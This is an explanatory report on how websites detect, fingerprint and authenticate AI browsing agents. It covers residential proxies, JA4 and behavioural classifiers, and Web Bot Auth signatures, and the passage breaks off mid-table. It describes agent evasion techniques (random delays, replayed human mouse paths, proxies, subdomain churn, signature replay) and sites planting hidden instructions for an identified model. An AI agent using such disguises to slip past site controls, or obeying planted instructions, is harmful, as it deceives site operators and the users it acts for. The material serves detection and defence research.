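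On May 14, a scraper hit the website of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism from 1.35 million IP addresses. Qurium's *#Op NutCracker* links this traffic to NetNut. The site's logs show only the home connections that the traffic passed through. If NetNut recorded which sites its customers requested, searching those records for this site on that day might identify a single customer account.

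Billing records alone would identify the biggest buyers. In the third quarter of 2025, two customers accounted for about 40% of Alarum's revenue, and the largest spent about $3.5 million, according to MarketBeat's summary of Alarum's earnings call (2025). But an invoice doesn't show which websites a customer visited. NetNut also let other companies sell its network under their own brands, so an account might belong to a reseller whose records are in another country or no longer exist.

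A large scrape is much easier to trace this way than a single purchase. Few providers could have supplied all 1.35 million addresses in one day, so investigators would have a short list of companies to ask. A shop investigating one suspicious order has only one address, which dozens of providers may have been selling.

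## Can a site recognise an agent by its software and behaviour?

A residential proxy doesn't change the browser's fingerprint, so a site can still try to recognise an agent's software from how it connects, what it reports about itself, and how it types and clicks. Several research groups tested this in 2026. They could distinguish the agents they had studied almost perfectly, but mostly on websites they had built themselves and with agents that weren't trying to hide.

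### What the proxy leaves unchanged

The TLS handshake comes first. Sites usually condense its list of encryption methods and optional extensions into a short code that they can look up. An older code, JA3, became unstable when Chrome began shuffling the order of the TLS extensions. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the newer JA4 sorts the extensions first, so their original order doesn't change the code.

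A JA4 code identifies the encryption software a program uses, and many programs use the same software. One program can also have several codes, such as one for a new connection and another for a resumed one. When Fayolle and colleagues gave a classifier only the JA4 codes from their honeysites, it identified the right tool less than half the time.

HTTP headers come next. Besides the User-Agent, they include the user's preferred language and the purpose of each request, and they can contradict each other. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT announced a "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window, and left out the preferred language. Browser Use broke the rules for describing a request's purpose 89% of the time. (One example of a violation is a request for an image embedded in a page that claims not to come from any page.)

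Once the page loads, its scripts can read browser properties such as screen size, fonts, time zone and the number of processor cores. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a single font, Calibri. Fayolle and colleagues had also seen the 13 cores. The agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but still pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut.

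Scripts can also record typing, scrolling and mouse movement. A person's pointer crosses the page in a continuous path, while all seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested jumped straight to where they clicked. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. Claude for Chrome normally filled a text field without pressing any keys.

When a local agent controls the user's own Chrome, the first three kinds of evidence mostly describe Chrome and the user's computer, so behaviour is the main evidence left. Fayolle and colleagues found that local agents often had the same JA4 code as a person's browser. Wang and colleagues found that Browser Use, Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas browser produced identical browser fingerprints on the same MacBook. A person using that laptop would probably produce a very similar one.

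A cloud agent's fonts, screen and processor can look odd for a household computer even if its IP address belongs to a household.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Seven agents each completed 1,000 runs, and 56 students did the tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 human sessions. The researchers recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones, trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions, and used it to label each remaining session as a human or one of the seven agents.

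The usual score for such a classifier is F1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table also shows results from Kang and colleagues, who studied a different set of agents.

| Evidence used | F1, Wang and colleagues | F1, Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TLS handshake | Not tested alone | 0.744 |
| HTTP headers | Not tested alone | 0.790 |
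| Browser properties | 0.822 | Not tested |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 0.852 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Everything collected | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Behaviour was clearly the best single kind of evidence in both studies, but it depends heavily on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of that recovery probably came from the classifier recognising the researchers' test machines, which visitors to a real shop wouldn't use.

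Behaviour also takes time to collect. The classifier's score levelled off after about a minute with all the evidence and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most agents finished their task within three minutes, so a shop that relied only on behaviour might not recognise an agent until it had finished or nearly finished.

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only Manus. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots and probably identified itself. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare. They had trained the classifier on hundreds of runs by each agent on the same website, and this test, too, covered only Cloudflare's free features.

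Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers while Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet browser were running, but the agents on the researchers' computers kept working. A site owner reading the block log could easily have thought the agents had been stopped.

### Telling one agent system from another

Kang and colleagues wanted to attribute traffic to particular agent systems. They sent six such systems through seven web pages, 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. The pages contained small traps, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel.

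In the network evidence, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical handshakes and headers, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from either. But all six systems behaved differently enough to be told apart. For example, only AutoGen (an open-source agent framework) and Browser Use clicked the hidden button, and the other four always skipped the last page.

Some of these differences may reflect the test more than the agents. An ordinary shop has no hidden-button puzzle, and agents would behave differently on other pages. All 30 people in the human group also used the same laptop, so the classifier could partly learn to recognise that laptop. However, removing the features most closely tied to a particular machine left the combined score at 1.

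The classifier could still make mistakes despite its perfect score on 30 people. If its false-alarm rate were 9%, it would have about a 6% chance of classifying all 30 correctly.

A brand name can cover several kinds of software. The "Claude" in this study controlled a browser through Anthropic's computer-use tools and typed text one character at a time. The Claude for Chrome extension that Wang and colleagues tested usually filled in the whole field at once. A shop that had learned to recognise one might miss the other, even though Anthropic makes both.

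### Finding the model behind the agent

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that shows the model each page and carries out its clicks. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model from its behaviour. They ran 14 models through the same harness on two sets of research questions on Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon, 1,050 tasks in all. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing, and the researchers calculated 41 features from these records.

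The classifier's average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task set, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. F1 for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. The average rose from 0.27 after 10 recorded events to 0.72 after 100.

Timing was the strongest clue, especially how long a model paused before acting and how much those pauses varied. The classifier could therefore have been recognising the servers running the model, so the researchers ran three models on different serving software. A classifier trained on one version still scored above 0.82 on the other. The researchers did not vary the hardware or its location.

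The harness mattered far more. The researchers used six of the models to train a classifier on one harness and test it on another. It scored between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses raised the score to at least 0.74. A classifier trained on Wikipedia also did poorly on Amazon, and vice versa. A site would therefore need examples from its own pages and from each harness likely to visit it.

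Retraining the classifier took about three seconds, but collecting the original examples took three days and $2,890 in model fees.

This study includes no human visitors and assumes that the site already knows the visitor is an agent, so its scores cannot be used to estimate how often a site would mistake a person for an agent.

### New agents and disguises

All three studies mainly test agents that the classifier has already seen, while a website has to deal with whatever arrives.

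| Study | Agents or models it hadn't seen | New versions | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Not tested | No planned test; ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint changed during the study | Not tested |
| Kang and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Discussed but not tested |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Tested; usually better than chance, but unreliable | Not tested | Tested random delays and a standard prompt |

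To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and checked whether the classifier labelled it as unknown. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, most models scored above 0.6. GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task set. Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to identify when it was included in the training data, scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets.

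Random delays between actions made the classifier much worse until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. In a test with four models, a standard set of browsing instructions also lowered the score, from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96. But a site can only retrain like this if it has correctly labelled examples of the disguised agent, and an agent that successfully passes as a person doesn't provide any.

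*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could pass as a person. Of four detectors that could only label a session "human" or "bot", three labelled between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human, and the fourth caught every agent. The researchers then trained new detectors with "agent" as a third label. These also caught every agent, even when the agents replayed mouse movements recorded from real people.

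The disguises failed because all the agents used Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers, which did not produce the same stream of mouse and scroll events as a physical device. The detectors were recognising Playwright rather than the language model's reasoning. The researchers did not test input produced without Playwright and expected that detecting it would require different methods.

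*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that the behavioural classifier released with *FP-Agent* labelled disguised agents as human in all 30 sessions with each of two browsers. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to agents used as their makers supply them. These may well be most of the agents a shop encounters, but an operator that pays for residential proxies has shown some interest in avoiding recognition.

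### Most visitors are not agents

As with relayed connections, false alarms matter more when agents are rare. Suppose 5% of a site's 1,000,000 visits come from agents and the rest from people. The site's detector catches 95% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of the human visits.

The detector flags 47,500 of the 50,000 agent visits and 1% of the 950,000 human visits, or 9,500. One in six of the 57,000 flagged visits is therefore human.

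| Agents' share of visits | False-alarm rate | Agent visits flagged | Human visits flagged | Human share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 5% | 3.16% | 47,500 | 30,020 | 39% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |

The false-alarm rate in the second row comes from *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), which looked for contradictions in browser fingerprints. Its rules wrongly flagged 3.16% of 2,206 requests from a page whose address the researchers had given only to students. The researchers suspected that some students had been experimenting with tools that change the User-Agent. The third row uses the share of agents that Packer counted in November 2026. At that share, about five in six flags would be wrong.

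None of the 2026 studies had enough human sessions to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 1%. Wang and colleagues tested on roughly 109 human sessions, so even if their classifier got all of them right, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. Choudhary and colleagues' three-way detectors mislabelled 0.7% to 1.5% of people, always as ordinary bots rather than agents.

In the first example, the site would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one person in 2,000, for only one flag in a hundred to fall on a person. Measuring a rate that low would take thousands of human sessions from a realistic mix of visitors.

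### Who gets mistaken for an agent?

The 9,500 mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Someone who uses a computer much as an agent does could be flagged on every visit.

A site that judges visitors by their behaviour may mistake people who don't use a mouse for bots. *Unintended Privacy Risks of Using Assistive Technology on Web Applications* describes how blind people often move through a page with the Tab key while a screen reader speaks each item aloud. In 2021, an analytics plug-in classified desktop visitors who never moved the mouse as probably bots. A forum user, catherine_kumseun (2021), pointed out in *WebsiteBot Plug-in and Flagging Users with Accessibility Challenges* that such a visitor could be a disabled person using a keyboard.

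Pasted text is also an unreliable sign of an agent. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) proposes a test that attributes an answer to a bot if it is pasted, or typed too quickly or too evenly. Several agents paste their text, but so do people who use password managers or write in another program first. Dictation software can also insert a whole phrase at once.

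A detector that considers many features might avoid these mistakes, because a keyboard user, for instance, still presses keys at a human pace. But the existing studies provide little evidence either way. Wang and colleagues recruited only undergraduates. Kang and colleagues' participants used the researchers' laptop, so they presumably didn't have their own assistive software. Choudhary and colleagues took their human data from people solving visual CAPTCHAs with a mouse, which leaves out the people most likely to be misclassified.

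Responding to a flag with a CAPTCHA makes the problem worse for many of the same people. According to Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025), screen reader users in a 2023–2024 survey ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web, ahead of unlabelled images and unexpected screen changes. A shop could instead use the flag only to slow requests or to ask for confirmation before an unusual purchase.

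### What the site learns about everyone else

A site has to observe all its visitors to find the agents, and the features that distinguish software can also distinguish people. Some of these features, such as how someone types or moves a mouse, don't change when that person deletes their cookies. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users in which browsing habits removed 78% to 85% of a person's anonymity within the first minute of a session.

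*Broken Access* (2026) confirmed that a website can detect ChromeVox, a screen reader that runs as a browser extension, and several similar tools. An attacker could use this to single out blind visitors. This risk also makes the accessibility problem harder to fix, because a detector that exempted screen readers would have to identify who was using one. An agent could also pretend to use one to get the exemption.

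Collecting less data would reduce the risk. With only two features, the rate of mouse events and a measure of sudden pointer jumps before clicks, Choudhary and colleagues' detector still caught every agent in their tests, and 99.4% of the sessions it labelled as agents were agents. A site could calculate a few such numbers in the visitor's browser without ever storing the full record of their movements. However, the two features were worse at separating people from ordinary bots, and they rely on the traces that Playwright leaves.

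Recognising agents can help an honest shop manage its traffic, but it can also put the people who send them at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious site could identify the model and then show it hidden instructions known to work against that model. The site could also lead an expensive model through confusing pages to run up the user's bill.

### What a match identifies

A successful match identifies the software but not who is operating it. Browser Use and Skyvern, for example, are open source, so anyone can run a copy. Identifying the model doesn't help much either, since many companies can build agents on GPT-5.4.

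A shop learns more when it recognises a company's own product. A correct match with ChatGPT Agent, for example, also points to its operator, OpenAI. The shop could ask the company for help, or apply a rule to everyone who uses the product, but it couldn't tell from the fingerprint which user had ordered the boots. Wang and colleagues put the number of paying users who might be behind a ChatGPT Agent match at 50 million, and Claude for Chrome has about 6 million users.

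Behavioural data can therefore reveal more about people who shop for themselves than about people who send an agent. A site can record the typing rhythm and mouse movements of someone who shops by hand, but if she sends an agent, it records the agent's patterns, which are much the same for all its users.

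## What does a signed request prove?

A site can recognise an agent by its fingerprint without the operator's help. An operator that wants sites to recognise its agent can add a digital signature to each request. A site can check the signature even if it has never dealt with the operator, and the check works whatever IP address the request comes from.

The main scheme for signing requests is Web Bot Auth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. The group's draft of September 1, 2026, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, could still change.

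### Signing without sharing a secret

An agent could identify itself with a password, but its operator would have to agree on a different one with each website, because any site that knew a shared password could use it to impersonate the agent to the others.

Public-key signatures avoid this problem. The operator generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, but cannot produce a signature for a different text.

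An example with tiny numbers shows how this is possible. Unless stated otherwise, each result is the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The operator chooses 7 as its private key and publishes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13, as its public key.
2. To sign a text, it picks a secret number to use once, say 3, and computes 2³ = 8.
3. It computes a hash of the text together with the 8. Suppose the hash is 4.
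4. It computes 3 + 4 × 7 = 31 and takes the remainder after dividing by 11, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. That leaves 9. The signature is the pair (8, 9).
5. Someone checking the signature computes 2⁹, which leaves 6, and 8 × 13⁴, which also leaves 6. The signature is valid.

The check uses the public key, the signature and the text, but not the private key, 7. If somebody changed the text so that its hash became 6, the second calculation would give 8 × 13⁶, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the check would fail.

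A forger could find this private key by trying a few numbers. Ed25519, a widely used signature method, does a similar calculation with points on a curve and private numbers of up to about 76 digits. Nobody has published a practical way to work out the private key from the public key.

### One signed request

Suppose the operator of the boots agent owns the domain agent.example, and the shop is at shop.example. At 10:00 UTC on December 1, 2026, the agent searches for boots. Its request includes three extra headers (an ellipsis marks a shortened value):

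```
GET /boots?size=39&max=120 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796119200;expires=1796119260;
    keyid="poqk…8r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:q7Xd…Zw==:
```

| Part | What it is for |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Gives the address where the shop can find the operator's public keys |
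| The list in brackets | Names the covered components, the parts of the request that the signature protects |
| `created` and `expires` | Give the start and end of the signature's validity, in seconds since the beginning of 1970 |
| `keyid` | Identifies the right public key by its hash |
| `tag` | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature, since other systems sign requests too |
| `Signature` | Contains the signature itself |

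The label `sig1` links the three headers, because a request can carry more than one signature.

The operator's software then assembles the text to sign:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796119200;expires=1796119260;
    keyid="poqk…8r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The first line is the name of the site receiving the request. The last line repeats the contents of `Signature-Input`, so nobody can extend the expiry time without invalidating the signature. Every Web Bot Auth signature must cover the `Signature-Agent` entry and either the site's name or the full address of the page. The signed text does not include the agent's IP address or, in this example, the page it asked for.

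### How the shop checks it

If the shop has no keys for agent.example, it fetches the operator's key directory from a fixed location on that domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The reply looks like this:

```
{"keys": [{"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519",
           "kid": "poqk…8r0U", "x": "JrQL…D0bs"}]}
```

The value labelled `x` is the public key. The shop selects the key that matches `keyid` and confirms that the signature has not expired. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against that text. If somebody sent the same headers to a different shop, the first line of the rebuilt text would contain that shop's name and the check would fail.

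The shop keeps a copy of the directory, so it doesn't need to fetch one for every request. Fetching the directory carries some risk because the visitor chooses its address. A malicious visitor could point the shop's server to an enormous file, or to a machine inside the shop's own network. Meunier and Major therefore advise sites to limit the size and duration of the download and to refuse private network addresses.

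The check has three possible outcomes. A signature is verified if everything matches and invalid if something doesn't. It is unverified if the shop doesn't have enough information to decide, for example because the directory is offline. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses similar labels in its website firewall, with separate ones for expired keys and unknown bots.

A shop can also leave the check to a company that sits in front of its website, such as Cloudflare. But according to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, last updated on August 27, 2026, Cloudflare would reject the example above because it accepts only an older form of `Signature-Agent`, without the label. The September draft requires agents to send the new form, though it allows sites to accept both.

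### Why the identifier is a URL

The shop recognises the agent by its Signature-Agent URL, the address that supplied the key, rather than by the key itself. The shop can log that URL and limit or block requests that use it, much as it does with IP addresses today.

This lets the operator change keys and still be recognized by sites. The operator adds the new key to its directory before using it, keeps the old key there until it expires, and then removes it. The `keyid` changes, because it is computed from the key, but the URL stays the same.

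Anyone can write OpenAI's URL in a header, so the URL alone doesn't prove who sent the request. The shop may attribute the request to that URL only after confirming that the key provided there verifies the signature.

For the same reason, the shop has to look up the URL and the key together. Suppose an impostor publishes its own key at impostor.example and sends the shop a correctly signed request, and the shop stores the key. The impostor then signs a second request with the same key but names agent.example as the Signature-Agent. If the shop looked up only the key, it would wrongly attribute the second request to agent.example.

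If the shop searches its stored keys by `keyid` alone, it finds the impostor's key, the signature matches, and the shop blames agent.example for whatever the impostor does. The real operator cannot detect or stop this, because the shop never fetches the directory at agent.example. If the shop searches for the URL and key together, it finds no such pair, so it fetches the directory, which doesn't contain the impostor's key.

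At a working-group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own URL, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). That person couldn't sign requests without the private key, but might try to register the public key as their own. To prevent this, Cloudflare requires operators to sign their directory with each key they want to use, which proves that they hold the private keys. The draft recommends such signatures but does not require them when a site fetches the directory itself.

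The fixed location for keys is reserved for whoever runs the domain, so a shop can treat keys found there as the domain owner's. The draft also lets operators publish keys at other addresses, which could include a file on a website where thousands of people have pages. The shop can then recognise the same file next time, but it shouldn't hold the website's owner responsible for the request.

### Nobody can cancel a stolen key at once

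If someone steals a private key, the operator can remove the public key from its directory. But sites that have stored a copy of the directory won't detect the removal until they refresh it, and the operator has no way to notify them.

Suppose the shop fetches the directory at 9:00 on Monday and is allowed to keep it for 24 hours, the period in one of the draft's examples. At 10:00 the operator discovers that its key has been stolen and immediately removes it from the directory. The shop could still accept the thief's requests until 9:00 on Tuesday and attribute them to the operator.

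Meunier and Major state that the protocol has no revocation mechanism and describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes limit how long a copied signature can be used, but they don't help much against someone who has the key, because that person can sign new requests with the current time.

A site should also stop accepting a key if the directory loads without it. If the directory doesn't load at all, the site must keep its stored copy, because otherwise a brief outage would cancel all of an operator's keys. But this rule might let a thief who knocked the directory offline keep using a stolen key for longer.

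A cloud agent's key is easier to protect because the operator can keep it on its own servers. If the operator of a local agent put the same private key in every copy of its browser extension, any user could extract it and sign whatever they liked. The operator would need another method, such as signing each request on a server.

### Reusing somebody else's signature

A person doesn't need the private key to reuse a signature. Anyone who sees a decrypted request can copy its three headers into their own request, which is called a replay. People who could do this include the shop's staff, the company protecting its website, and anyone who steals their logs.

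The signature in the boots example covers the shop's name but not the page, so until it expires, it would also be valid on a request for a different page or a request to place an order. It would not work at any other shop.

The risk that someone will copy and reuse a signature depends on who can see it. In April 2025, Dennis Jackson asked on the project's mailing list whether an agent needed a fresh signature for every request, since only parties the site trusts would see the signature on an encrypted connection. Meunier (2025) agreed that encryption reduced the risk of impersonation and said the draft let each site decide whether to allow reuse.

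The simplest protection is to make signatures expire quickly. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare advises operators to use much shorter periods and says that a minute is often enough. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces an August 2025 request from an OpenAI agent whose signature was valid for an hour.

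| Signature lifetime | Where it comes from | Replays at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Recommended maximum in the draft | 86,400 |
| 1 hour | OpenAI request in 2025 | 3,600 |
| 1 minute | Cloudflare's advice | 60 |

Some of the draft's test examples stay valid for 100 years so that developers can keep using them, and come with a warning not to copy those settings.

An operator can also make a signature cover more of the request. OpenAI's signature covered the page's path and the request's method, which shows whether the request is fetching a page or submitting something to it. Someone who copied the signature could therefore reuse it only for the same kind of request to the same path. A signature can cover the full address too, including search terms such as the boot size, but it then fails if a server along the way reorders those terms.

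None of these options protects what the agent submits in the body of a request, such as a delivery address in an order form. To protect the body, the agent has to add a hash of it to the request and include that hash in what it signs. The draft doesn't require this because most automated requests only fetch pages, and because the agent would have to hold each upload in memory to compute the hash before sending the request.

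Even a signature that covers the whole request can't stop someone from sending an exact copy of it. A site can block copies if the operator includes a nonce, a random value used only once, in each request. The site records each nonce and refuses it the second time. A large site must share that record instantly among all its servers, or two copies that arrive at different servers at the same moment could both get through. Cloudflare recommends including a nonce but does not check whether it has seen one before.

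### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching one published at the URL signed the covered parts of the request. The four questions about attribution get very different answers:

| Question | What the shop learns from a valid signature |
|---|---|
| Which connection or device sent the request? | Nothing |
| Which software sent it? | Nothing for certain, since any program can use the key |
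| Which operator is responsible? | Which URL supplied the key, but not who controls that URL |
| Which user gave the instruction? | Nothing |

Identifying the operator behind a URL requires outside knowledge. The OpenAI request named chatgpt.com, which is widely known to be run by OpenAI. If the request had named a domain registered the day before, the shop could have used the signature to recognise the same party on a later visit, but not to find out who it was.

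A signature also doesn't show that the agent is honest or has permission to do what it is doing. A scammer can publish keys and sign every request correctly. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. The woman who wants boots therefore stays anonymous unless she logs in.

A dishonest operator can also abandon a URL that sites have blocked and start again with another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The owner of one domain can cheaply create thousands of subdomains, each with its own key directory and therefore its own identifier. If a shop gave every new URL a fresh allowance of 100 requests an hour, an operator could evade the limit without paying for any proxies. The shop should therefore give a signer extra privileges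 only once it has some reason to trust that URL.

Signatures can make responsibility clearer when two companies are involved. In the dispute over Perplexity's crawling, Cloudflare seemed to have identified a browser but could not show which of BrowserBase's customers was using it. With Web Bot Auth, BrowserBase could sign a request as the browser service and Perplexity could sign the same request as its customer, and the site would see both companies' URLs. But BrowserBase's signature would show only that it had forwarded a request containing Perplexity's signature, not that Perplexity had authorised it to act.

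### From a general standard to a disputed draft

The signature format is older than AI agents. *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020) described a general way to sign parts of a web request so the signature stays valid even if servers change other parts on the way. The IETF published the finished standard in 2024 as RFC 9421. Web Bot Auth adds rules for automated visitors, such as which parts to sign and where to find the key.

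Meunier posted the first two drafts in April 2025 and brought them to the IETF's HTTP group on May 14. The IETF approved a charter for a separate working group that October. An early version, *DRAFT Charter*, warned that the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of automated clients. The approved version, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), is milder and asks the group to consider the burden on bots and websites and to take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

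Less than two weeks later, several participants at the group's meeting in Montréal questioned whether the group was solving the right problem. Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer organisation whose bot checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it different prices. The IETF minutes also record that Brian Campbell suggested a less demanding alternative, in which the client presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection.

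That alternative would also work through a residential proxy, since the exit node doesn't decrypt anything. But many sites have a company such as Cloudflare decrypt their traffic first, and the certificate would go no further than that company. The company can forward a signature in the headers to the site's own server.

One of the chairs, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. Eric Rescorla, who had argued at the meeting for protecting anonymous browsing, later co-wrote an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). It proposes a system that would let sites admit and rate-limit bots they want without linking a request to a particular sender.

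The working group nevertheless adopted Meunier and Major's draft on September 1, 2026. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* lists April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the organisation's steering group, so the working group was already behind schedule. Adoption makes the draft the group's starting point but does not make it a standard.

### A signed request behind a home address

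Suppose the operator sends the signed boots request through the television in Lyon. The three headers are encrypted, so the television cannot read, copy or remove them. The shop receives a household's IP address and a valid signature from agent.example. If the next request comes from a different home, the signature still leads to the same URL.

The shop can therefore limit the agent by URL, however often its address changes. If the limit applied to agent.example, the cloud operator would gain nothing from the 200 addresses it needed to get around a per-address limit. The limit would have to be much higher, though, because all the operator's customers share the URL. At 100 requests an hour, they could make only five 20-page purchases an hour between them.

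Signatures also help the household. If the agent misbehaves, the shop can block agent.example instead of the address in Lyon, so the family can keep buying things at the shop.

An agent can avoid identifying itself by leaving the headers out. The shop then has only the clues it had before, such as the household's IP address and the browser's fingerprint. The working group's charter excludes methods for telling non-participating bots from people, so later drafts aren't meant to fill this gap.

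A missing signature isn't evidence of hiding either. People's own browsers don't normally sign requests, and neither do many honest bots. Meunier and Major write that a site can't tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a person or a program, or is trying to evade anything. The exception is when a request is labeled as coming from an agent whose operator is known to sign everything, because a missing signature is then a good reason to suspect an impostor. But this check doesn't catch a hidden agent that presents itself as an ordinary Chrome user, and a shop that refused all unsigned requests would turn away almost all its human customers.

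## Why would an agent sign its requests if it can hide?

An operator that signs its agent's requests gives every website an easy way to block the agent, slow it down or charge it for access. If the operator leaves out the signature and routes the requests through a home connection, the agent can often pass as an ordinary visitor. Whether signing is worthwhile depends on what the agent needs to do on a site and how the site treats agents it recognises.

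### What the operator weighs

In the terms used earlier, hiding costs an operator c + p × L, the price of the proxy plus the expected loss from detection. Signing has other costs, because some sites refuse an agent they can identify and others charge it. Let a be the share of sites that admit the signed agent, v the value of a visit and f the fee. The operator does better by signing when

c + p × L > (1 − a) × v + f

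The proxy costs in this table come from the earlier price examples. The other numbers are invented to show how the choice works.

| Operator | Value of a visit | Cost of hiding | Cost of signing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent; 5% of shops refuse it | $1.00 per purchase | $0.20 + 10% × $1.00 = $0.30 | 5% × $1.00 = $0.05 | Sign |
| Research agent; 60% of news sites refuse it | $0.02 per article | $0.0005 + 10% × $0.02 = $0.0025 | 60% × $0.02 = $0.012 | Hide |
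| Research agent; every news site admits it for $0.002 | $0.02 per article | $0.0025 | $0.002 | Sign and pay |
| Scraper; every site refuses it | $0.005 per page | $0.0004 | 100% × $0.005 = $0.005 | Hide |

A shop usually wants the sale, so it has a reason to admit the shopping agent. The user must also give a name, delivery address and card number at checkout, so a home IP address conceals little. With these numbers, signing is better unless more than 30% of shops refuse the agent.

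The research agent is less welcome, because a news site funded by advertising earns nothing when software reads the article and a person reads only the summary. The scraper gains nothing from signing, since a signature would only help the site identify and block it.

A local agent has less reason to sign than a cloud agent. It already uses its owner's connection, so c is zero, and it is harder to detect. If the chance of detection were 2%, not signing would cost the shopping agent's operator 2 cents per purchase, compared with 5 cents for signing.

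An operator could also sign where its agent is welcome and hide everywhere else. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots for allegedly doing something similar. Cloudflare says that losing trusted status across more than 20% of web domains is a strong deterrent.

That threat can change the research agent's choice. Suppose recognition is worth $1 million a year to its operator, and making 10 million hidden visits a year carries a 20% chance of losing it. The expected loss is $200,000, or $0.02 per visit. This raises the cost of hiding to $0.0225 per article, more than the $0.012 cost of signing. But an operator that has no recognition to lose can ignore the threat.

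### Who signs so far

OpenAI signs the requests its cloud browser makes. Its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and the hosting company Vercel as checking the signatures automatically. At launch, the browser could not log in to websites or complete payments.

Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, the name its cloud-hosted agents use, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. A site therefore can't dismiss a Google-Agent request as fake just because it is unsigned. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agents as well.

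Amazon rents out AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser for agents. It can sign requests and register the agent's identity with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025). Each customer can turn signing on or off.

The same browser can also send its traffic through proxies that customers supply, for example to check prices in another region, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports proxy configuration* (2026). These could presumably include residential proxies, so a shop might receive a request with Amazon's signature from a household's IP address. Someone who wants to see Brazilian prices may need a Brazilian IP address without wanting to hide that an agent is making the request.

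Browserbase, the cloud browser company from the Perplexity dispute, also signs its requests. In its announcement, the company compares the signature to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many partners accept it.

The card networks have started to use signatures too. Rijo reports that Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth in October 2025. These schemes give shopping agents another reason to sign, but don't give one to scrapers that don't buy anything.

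Signing was still very rare at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents using public information and correspondence with their developers.

| What the developers documented | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
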